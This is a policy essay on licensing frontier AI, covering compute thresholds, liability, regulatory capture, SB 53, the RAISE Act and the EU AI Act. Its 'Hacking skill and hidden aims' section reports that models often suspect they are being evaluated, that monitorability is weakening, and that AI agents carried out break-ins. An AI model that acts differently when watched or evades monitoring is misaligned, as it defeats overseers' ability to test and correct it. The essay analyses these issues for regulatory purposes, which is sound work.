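A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad as ordinary models grow past it. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, and 2 had used more than 10²⁶. It projected 103 to 306 models above the lower threshold and 45 to 148 above the higher one by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030.

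All these figures are uncertain because many developers do not disclose how much computation they used. An Epoch AI list that ends in mid-2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵ and 22 more that might be. Where Epoch infers computation from test scores, its estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put the 6 × 10²⁵ model above the American threshold. It has no estimate for most of the leading closed models of 2026. A regulator could demand the real numbers, but it would still have to plan its staffing around forecasts this uncertain.

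The workload would be steadier if the threshold rose with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 will be within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. But a developer would need to know the size of its competitors' largest runs to tell whether it was covered, and efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 would still fall below the threshold. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of compute as a filter among the main obstacles to its own licensing scheme, and calls on researchers to find a better filter before any government adopts the scheme.

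### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating according to the developer rather than the model. Under their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They thought this would need updating less often than a compute threshold, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

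They compared AI developers with banks. A failure inside a bank can make a sound product risky overnight, whereas a drug does not usually become more dangerous because its manufacturer makes a mistake after shipping it. AI companies have similar internal risks. An employee might sabotage safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that belongs to no particular model. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other can provide information about biological weapons. A rule triggered by one model's properties could fail to cover these risks.

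Regulating companies would also avoid arguments about when an updated model counts as new. Each company could report regularly on any major new abilities it had found, and report important decisions in between, whether or not it called the model new.

A developer could try to split its spending between subsidiaries to stay under the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this problem was manageable, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They were much less confident about dealing with the spread of dangerous abilities to developers far below the threshold, and admitted they had no very good answer.

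A firm that copied the leaders' methods for $100 million would need no licence, even if its model had the abilities that worried the legislature. The trigger is therefore better suited to licensing developers, with rules on security and staff, than to finding every dangerous model.

### If the technology keeps getting cheaper

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in June 2023 on the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, that no boundary between licensed and unlicensed models could be enforced for long. Criminals can ignore a licensing law, so a government would have to monitor data centres for unauthorised training. But the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so more people can afford to train a given model, and stopping them takes more intrusive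 surveillance and more foreign cooperation. Training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then among the most capable open language models, took 384 processors 60 days, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated would cost under $1 million. They wrote that a licence would "at most, buy a few years".

*Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*, an AI Snake Oil piece written with Stanford researchers, argued that governments should concentrate on defending "attack surfaces", the places where attacks land. For disinformation, these are social media platforms, and for hacking, the software that contains the flaws. Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and whether or not its developer had a licence.

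The opposing view is based on the damage one attack could do. If enough people want to cause mass casualties and a model makes it much easier, somebody will probably try, so governments should stop such models from spreading. Toner describes this reasoning in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and rejects it. A more modest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the technology will spread anyway, but a licence would delay it and give defenders time to prepare.

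The time available depends on how far open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, trail closed ones. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

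Other estimates are similar. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older in hacking and one about six months older in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026, and that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in hacking. The tests differ, so these figures do not establish a trend, but in all of them the head start is a matter of months, well below Narayanan and Kapoor's maximum of a few years.

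A licence would not necessarily delay the arrival of an open-weight equivalent. Suppose an American regulator holds back a model for two months while software companies use it to find flaws in their own products. Nobody outside can misuse the model during that time. But if Chinese developers are making progress independently, an open-weight equivalent will arrive on the same date as it would have without the delay. It will arrive later only if they were relying on the American model, for example by distilling it. Koonin (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Regulating AI Development* between domestic uses of AI, which a government can regulate fairly easily, and development at a global frontier, which it largely cannot.

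Four to seven months is still useful for repairing software, but it is probably too short to prepare for a new pathogen, and AISI warned against applying its results to anything but hacking. The time may also be wasted. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations in June 2026, as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months.

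In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack. No licensing body can recall GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

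## Whether safety tests can support a decision to grant or refuse

The board that decides on Heron, the invented model in the licensing example, could mistakenly approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. Better tests would reduce both mistakes. With its current tests, a stricter board will approve fewer dangerous models but refuse more safe ones.

People notice a bad approval much more readily than a bad refusal. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts. Everyone could see afterwards that somebody should have tested it for toxicity. When a regulator keeps a good medicine off the market for a year, some patients may die for lack of it, but hardly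 anyone connects those deaths to the regulator. Officials who expect blame only for bad approvals therefore have a reason to approve too slowly.

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. After the Massengill deaths, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required trials of whether the drug worked. A licence for AI would likewise put the burden on the developer, and a model whose safety was in doubt would stay off the market. Under ordinary law, a company may release its product, and whoever objects has to prove the harm. The burden of proof therefore matters most where tests are poor, because more cases will be in doubt.

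### What a 30-day review is worth

Suppose that releasing Heron has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and that each day of a 30-day review costs $20 million, mostly in delayed benefits. All the figures in this example are invented. The expected harm is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, and the review costs 30 × $20 million, or $600 million. If *d* is the chance that the review would catch the danger and prevent the harm, the review pays only if

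*d* × $1 billion > $600 million

which means that *d* has to be more than 60%. This is harder to achieve than it looks, because catching a danger and preventing it are separate steps. If the tests would find the danger 80% of the time, and the regulator would then manage to prevent the harm 75% of the time, the review only breaks even.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of harm. At 2%, a review that works 30% of the time breaks even, but at 0.5%, even a perfect review costs more than it saves. Experts' estimates of most catastrophic risks from AI differ by much more than the gap between 0.5% and 2%.

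The simple model leaves out the cost of refusing safe models. Suppose the review wrongly blocks 2% of them, and each mistake loses $10 billion of benefits. That adds about $200 million to the expected cost, and the review now has to work about 80% of the time. Wrong refusals can also outnumber right ones when danger is rare. If 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a test that catches 80% of them will stop 8, along with about 20 of the 990 safe ones.

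Other omissions make the review look worse than it is. A developer that expects a strict examination may build a safer model, so the review can prevent harm even if it finds nothing. The board may also complete its next review faster because of what it learns from Heron. A society may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster from which it could not recover, as householders do when they buy fire insurance. But if a competitor will release an equally dangerous model two months later, stopping Heron only postpones the harm. The sum also ignores who bears the losses. Delay costs Calder and its customers money, while an epidemic would harm people who had never heard of Heron.

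### When permission works better than lawsuits

The government could instead let Calder release Heron and make the company pay for any harm. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), the economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or prior regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

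A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts two of these factors into a formula. A company facing only the threat of lawsuits chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company takes more care, *q* is the chance that victims sue, *h* is the harm, and *y* is everything the company owns, which is the most it can pay out. For society, the cost to minimise is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. Suppose an accident would do $2 trillion of harm, the company has $200 billion, and there is an even chance that victims sue it and win. The company then expects to pay $100 billion after an accident, a twentieth of the harm, so it will spend too little on care.

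A developer might be unable to pay for the damage from a catastrophe, which is a strong reason to regulate catastrophic risks in advance. This is a weak reason to regulate most present harms in advance, because a large developer can afford to compensate for them.

A company's chance of escaping a lawsuit also varies. The falsely accused person knows whom to sue, but the victim of a well-written fraudulent email usually cannot tell which model wrote it. Courts could raise damages to compensate. If victims sue only one culprit in five, damages of five times the harm restore the incentive to take care, according to Shavell's encyclopaedia article *liability for accidents* (2008). But the company is less likely to be able to pay larger damages.

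Companies usually understand their own products better than officials do, which favours lawsuits over regulation. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to use what it knows, while a regulator in Shavell's model has to apply one standard to everyone. A single standard does less harm when companies pose similar risks, as a handful of frontier developers may. Developers are also often surprised by what their own models can do, and the government may know something that none of them does, such as secret intelligence about foreign hackers. Shavell extended the model to cover this last case, in which regulation can correct companies that all underestimate the same risk.

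Lawsuits cost nothing to administer until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to examine many harmless models. But lawsuits are expensive when they do occur. Shavell cited estimates that running the system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. For a few frontier models a year, the expense of paying examiners seems small compared with the harm at stake, and delay is the more serious objection to licensing.

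The factors favour requiring prior permission where the risk is an epidemic, and relying on lawsuits where the harm is a false accusation. Governments can also use both, which Shavell found is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without lawsuits, because the riskier companies will exceed it for fear of being sued. The exception is a risk for which a company could pay so little of the damages, or would be sued so rarely, that liability adds nothing. Mass-casualty harms probably come close to this.

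The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer allowed for mistakes by both courts and regulators, and found that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's value to society exceeds the expected harm from too little care. An AI licence on those terms would protect a developer from being sued over an approved model, so people it could harm would depend entirely on the quality of the regulator's tests for protection.

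Shavell's analysis assumes that a regulator can see how much care a company takes and knows roughly what that care achieves. It gives good reasons to doubt that lawsuits protect against catastrophe, but it doesn't show that a regulator could write useful tests for an AI model.

### How far the drug analogy goes

The analogy with medicines is strongest where companies would otherwise not run the tests. Massengill had a laboratory but did not check whether its medicine was poisonous, and a rule that made sales depend on evidence of safety would have given it a reason to. AI developers are similarly tempted to test too little when a competitor is about to release something.

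Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the rest of the analogy in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They thought a simple form of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly and identified four areas of poor fit.

An AI product is hard to define for licensing. A pill has a fixed composition, but a developer can retrain a model, and a customer can connect it to new tools that give it abilities nobody tested. The activities that make AI dangerous are also spread among many parties. The developer, the cloud provider, the company that builds an application and the person who uses it may each contribute to the same harm, but only one of them would have applied for the licence.

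The risks from AI may also spread beyond the people who use it. Most drugs have side effects only for the people who take them, so a trial can look for harm in its own participants. But a model that helps someone start an epidemic would harm people far outside any trial.

The remaining problem is deep uncertainty, in which nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes. Drug regulators can often estimate a risk like the invented 1% in the Heron example, because researchers can give a medicine to several thousand people and count the heart attacks. AI regulators cannot estimate the chance that a model will cause a disaster, because nobody can release it in several thousand separate worlds and see how often one happens.

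Carpenter and Ezell expected that better evaluation methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, could help overcome some of these problems, and they did not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. The FDA had to wait 24 years after 1938 for the power to require trials of effectiveness, which gives some support to their view but also shows how long the process may take.

### Whether a regulator could write the tests

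Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, asked whether suitable tests exist and whether an agency could apply them. Their main technical objection is that good tests before sale imitate how people will use the product, and a general-purpose model has no typical use to imitate. They borrowed the term "taskless" to describe such models. Crash tests, by contrast, work because engineers know what road accidents are like.

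This objection is more serious for present harms than for catastrophic ones. An examiner testing whether a model discriminates needs to know what it will be used for, such as sorting job applications or diagnosing skin cancer, and on whom. Testing whether it can break into a computer network requires much less knowledge of its customers. Examiners can test for a short list of dangerous abilities without predicting every use, although the list may be incomplete.

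Even a specific ability is easy to test badly. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explained how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. The test showed that chatbots could supply the information, but not that they made anyone more dangerous. To test that, an examiner has to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only a search engine. We can learn little about later models from the Wikipedia comparison, so a licensing board would need to make a similar comparison for each one. If laboratory skill and materials are the real obstacle to making a pathogen, as Guha and colleagues suggested, controls on laboratories and their suppliers may achieve more than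 a licence for AI.

Updates are another difficulty, because a regulator has to decide when one is large enough to need a new licence. The FDA, which has faced the same question with AI in medical devices, has begun to let manufacturers submit a plan for future changes with the original application, so that one approval covers limited updates. The plan does not cover use in a new setting or with a new group of patients. That exclusion is sensible for a device that reads X-rays, but almost every customer of a general-purpose model uses it in a new setting.

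The FDA's record is the best evidence that an agency can license AI. It approved its first device with machine learning in 1995 and had approved 950 by August 2024, including 221 in 2023. These are narrow tools that can be tested on known patients, so approving them doesn't show that the FDA could judge a frontier model. The FDA's drug reviews have also become much quicker since the 1980s, but researchers cited by Guha and colleagues thought the agency had saved some of that time by accepting less evidence. An AI regulator under pressure to finish in 30 days could easily do the same.

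Secrecy before release also hides faults, because outsiders find many of them only when they can use a model. Guha and colleagues proposed that regulators first try tests in a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which companies experiment with a new product before its general release. Such trials in the financial industry have helped regulators learn. A sandbox would be a reasonable first step, though a small trial will seldom reveal rare or deliberate misuse.

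Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, warned that creating the agency, the criteria and the test standards would take months or years. That was a good argument against requiring licences immediately, but it is also a reason to start preparing early, because the work will take just as long whenever a government begins.

### Hacking skill and hidden aims

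By the end of 2026, evaluators could measure hacking ability fairly well. They give the model a computer system to attack and see whether it gets in. They can set the same task for models of different ages, which is how AISI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models. Such a test gives better grounds for refusing a model than for approving it, because a successful attack proves that the model has the ability, at least against that target, while a failed one may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools or too little time.

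Tests of biological risk are harder to interpret. An evaluator can test what information a model can give about pathogens, but cannot let amateurs try to make a pathogen with its help, so someone has to infer the last and most important step, whether the amateurs would succeed.

Misaligned aims, meaning goals that a model's developer did not intend, are the hardest to measure because the resulting conduct may appear only in rare circumstances. Suppose Heron behaves well in 3,000 independent tests. Calder can then be 95% confident only that Heron misbehaves less than once in 1,000 similar occasions, by a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials). But a popular model may handle millions of requests a day. The calculation also assumes that Heron behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

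That assumption has become doubtful because models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model might have behaved identically without that suspicion, but good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model may know that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem.

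Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models the company had by mid-July 2026 as low, where Anthropic had previously called it very low. The rating depends on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally. Only part of the support for the last claim comes from testing the finished models. The rest comes from experience with earlier models and the study of how training can go wrong. Anthropic listed several ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

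In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A method that would give the answer "low" whether the risk was low or high provides hardly any evidence. In terms of the Heron example, nobody knows whether *d* is 60% or close to zero.

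The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Under a licence, a disagreement like that could decide whether a company may proceed.

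Better access doesn't make an evaluator independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it shares a building with some employees of AI companies and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. A licensing law could fix the second problem by giving examiners a legal right of access, but it would not give them a way to detect a model's hidden aims. Ajeya Cotra, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), argues that people are already discussing how to audit companies' safety claims even though there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests.

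A licence that relies on monitoring after approval to catch what the tests missed relies on a safeguard that is getting worse. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another, reading both its actions and the text in which it reasons about what to do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that in AISI's tests before release, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. It also reported that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, as the break-ins by AI agents earlier in 2026 had shown.

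A licensing board at the end of 2026 could therefore refuse a model for its hacking ability on fairly good evidence. But Calder could not prove that Heron had no dangerous aims, so a board that required such proof would have to refuse every sufficiently capable model, while one that had to prove dangerous aims itself would approve nearly all of them. It is more practical to attach conditions that inspectors can check, such as secure storage of the weights and strict limits on which systems Heron can reach. These would reduce the damage a misaligned model could do, but the board would still have to judge how well they protected against a model more capable than any it had seen.

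## Who gains from licensing, and why legislatures passed disclosure laws instead

Large companies can afford secure storage, inspections and months of testing more easily than small ones. In 2023 several well-known AI researchers suspected that this was why some of the largest companies were asking for licences. If they were right, licensing would be an unusual case of regulatory capture, because the companies would have shaped the rules to their advantage before a regulator existed.

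### The case against the companies that asked

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. He thought the fear was mistaken and that burdensome licensing would be a bad response to it anyway.

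On X that month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Meta also had an interest, since it published its models' weights and a strict licence could have stopped it from doing so.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, gave a fuller argument in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), written partly in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot ensure that nobody will use it for harm. A regulator that requires this assurance will therefore prevent developers from releasing model weights. The developer's own staff will still have full access, and will be able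 to do much more with the model than customers who see only a restricted product. Anyone who wants power will then try to join, control or steal from the few organisations with access. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep the technology widely available. On his argument, licensing could concentrate power in this way even if everyone supported it in good faith.

A fixed compliance cost burdens smaller developers more than larger ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that a licence costs $30 million per model in tests, security and paperwork, whatever the model's size. A developer that spends $3 billion on a model pays an extra 1%, while a challenger that spends $150 million pays an extra 20%. The larger company may still gain from licensing if the cost keeps the challenger out of the market.

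Established companies could also influence what the tests measure. Anderljung and colleagues wanted industry experts to help write the safety standards, and much of the relevant expertise is inside a few companies. Experts from those companies could easily favour methods their employers already use, without meaning to exclude anyone.

### Why exempting small firms only partly answers this

Supporters of licensing, including Altman, reply that small firms would be exempt. This is a good answer for university laboratories and for start-ups that build on another company's model.

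An exemption for small developers does less to help a challenger that spends $150 million, the kind of company most likely to take business from the leaders. If the exemption ends at $100 million, the challenger loses it just as it becomes a serious competitor. The exemption also does nothing for small firms that use a large company's open-weight model. If that company must be able to withdraw a model, it cannot publish the weights, however much it spends on compliance.

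The effect on competition also depends on the kind of threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Grok 4 would need a licence but the equally capable Kimi K2.5 would not. A company that mainly wanted to keep out efficient rivals would therefore have little reason to ask for a threshold based on computation.

### What research on capture and approval has found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and asked what regulatory capture would look like. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Ng and LeCun had warned of nearly the opposite, a strict regime that kept competitors out.

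Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and remedies officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, and academic capture, in which industry influences the researchers governments rely on for advice, came up in 10. These are expert opinions about how influence works and don't measure how much any particular law changed, but they suggest that a company can capture AI policy without wanting a licence.

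Data on medical devices provide a better measure of how approval affects competition. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern studied how long the FDA took to approve high-risk devices. The first company to submit a new kind of device waited about 7.2 months (34%) longer than later entrants. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology made little difference to approval times, but they fell considerably after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device.

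An AI licence might work similarly. The leading developer would wait while the regulator decided what evidence to demand, and its competitors would then apply with the requirements already written. As of 2024, no lead in the field had lasted more than a year, so a seven-month delay could erase most of the leader's advantage. On this evidence, a company at the frontier has good reason to dislike approval regulation, even if it may have told the Senate otherwise.

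But Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first to enter a new device market, as one would expect if a long and uncertain review is harder for them to afford. This supports the critics' concern about entry, although Stern did not measure whether established companies became more profitable. Publishing clear test requirements early would help small firms most.

### How the companies' positions changed

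The companies' later conduct also tests the accusation. A company that wanted licensing to shut out competitors should have welcomed binding rules when legislators proposed them, but OpenAI mostly did not.

OpenAI had been lobbying for lighter rules before Altman's testimony. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had urged European officials the year before not to treat its general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, a classification that would have brought stricter duties. Altman's public call for licensing a few months later covered systems more capable than those OpenAI was selling, so the two positions are technically consistent. They also suited the company very well, since it would have faced light rules immediately and strict ones later.

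In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that was much milder than licensing. OpenAI opposed it in an August letter, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and arguing that frontier safety was a matter for the federal government. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments in July, including weaker enforcement before any harm had occurred. After Wiener accepted many of them, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned the competing developer xAI, supported the bill.

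By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. On 8 May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, the Washington Post reported. He had recommended such a requirement to another Senate committee about two years earlier, and the models of 2025 were closer than GPT-4 to the systems he had in mind then.

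OpenAI's position moved again in 2026. In June it published a blueprint for federal legislation, and in September *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of talks on an AI safety bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. The negotiators' draft would have given Washington the power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have overridden state AI laws, as OpenAI had wanted since at least 2025. The company's support for the talks does not show which provision it cared about more.

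By then, others in the industry besides OpenAI wanted some kind of law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were growing more urgent, but that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act on them.

This history fits the experts' fear of weak regulation better than Ng's and LeCun's fear of a licence that locks out competitors. OpenAI called for licensing before any bill existed but opposed binding rules once one was proposed. But companies' interests differ, and Anthropic's qualified support for SB 1047 is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation. By 2026 the more plausible route to regulatory capture was federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones. A company could support a mild federal law mainly because it would remove stricter duties in several states.

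### Why the governor vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have set safety rules for developers without requiring them to get permission to train or release a model. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer would have judged that risk itself. An outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued it for breaking the law.

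Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, on grounds quite different from the industry's complaints about cost. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even when it performed only basic functions.

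In the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he did not think the state had to leave the matter to Congress. But he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He also pointed to the many bills he had recently signed against specific, known risks from AI.

Newsom's point that small models can also be dangerous has held up well, since the computation needed for a given ability has fallen. His objection that the bill ignored where a model is deployed is less convincing for the dangers that SB 1047 covered. A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone can get access to it, and a thief may not deploy it in any setting that a regulator would call high-risk. Newsom also rejected the bill for covering too few models when the practical alternative,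 at least that year, was to cover none.

### What California, New York and Illinois passed

Newsom asked a group of academic experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation. Wiener wrote a new bill along similar lines, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law applies to very large models and places its heaviest duties on developers with large revenues.

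Those developers must publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what results would make them add safeguards, how they protect their weights and how they decide on release and internal use. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include their risk assessments in that report. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, which a licence required only for release might not cover. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers.

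New York came closer to a ban on unsafe releases. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text much closer to California's. The industry's opposition continued after the bill passed. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fundraising group whose backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state assembly.

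Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds the most important duty missing from the other two laws, an audit by an independent third party. The Future of Privacy Forum noted this while the bill awaited signature. Illinois had enacted the bill by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
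|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
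| Government approval before release | No | No | No |

Disclosure laws were easier to pass than licensing because they required less of companies and states. Leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and a state could require them to continue without creating an agency able to evaluate models. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. That argument is fairly strong as long as nobody can write reliable tests for hidden aims, because a state can enforce a reporting deadline without knowing whether a model is safe.

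The disadvantage is that the company largely sets its own standard. A developer breaks the law if it skips the frequent testing it promised, so one that promises little may comply by doing little. Publication puts some pressure on such a developer, since customers, employees and journalists can compare it with competitors, but the state cannot block the release of its model. The fines are also tiny compared with the cost of a frontier model. If releasing a model a month earlier is worth $600 million to a company, as in the earlier example of a 30-day review, a $1 million fine would do little to delay the release.

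### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws, which mostly require providers to explain what they do. Under the Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act has separate duties for high-risk uses.

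The duties have applied since August 2025. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet them. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market, explaining why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They do not have to wait for the AI Office to agree, so this is closer to registration with supporting evidence than to a licence. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show compliance in some other way.

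The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, several hundred times the usual American maximum for one violation. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is similar to revoking a licence.

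### The federal bill closest to a licence

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework never became a licensing law. In September 2025 they introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, potentially including a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it deployed it anyway. The department would also propose to Congress a permanent system for government oversight of advanced AI.

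This is the closest of the federal bills to a licence because developers would have to go through a government programme before releasing a model. But the bill would only require them to take part in the tests, and sets no result that a model must achieve. If Heron did badly, its developer could apparently still release it after cooperating fully, unless the department or Congress later added a pass mark. Without a pass mark, nobody has to prove that a model has no dangerous aims, but the government also gives up the power to refuse release over a bad result, which is what distinguishes a licence from compulsory testing.

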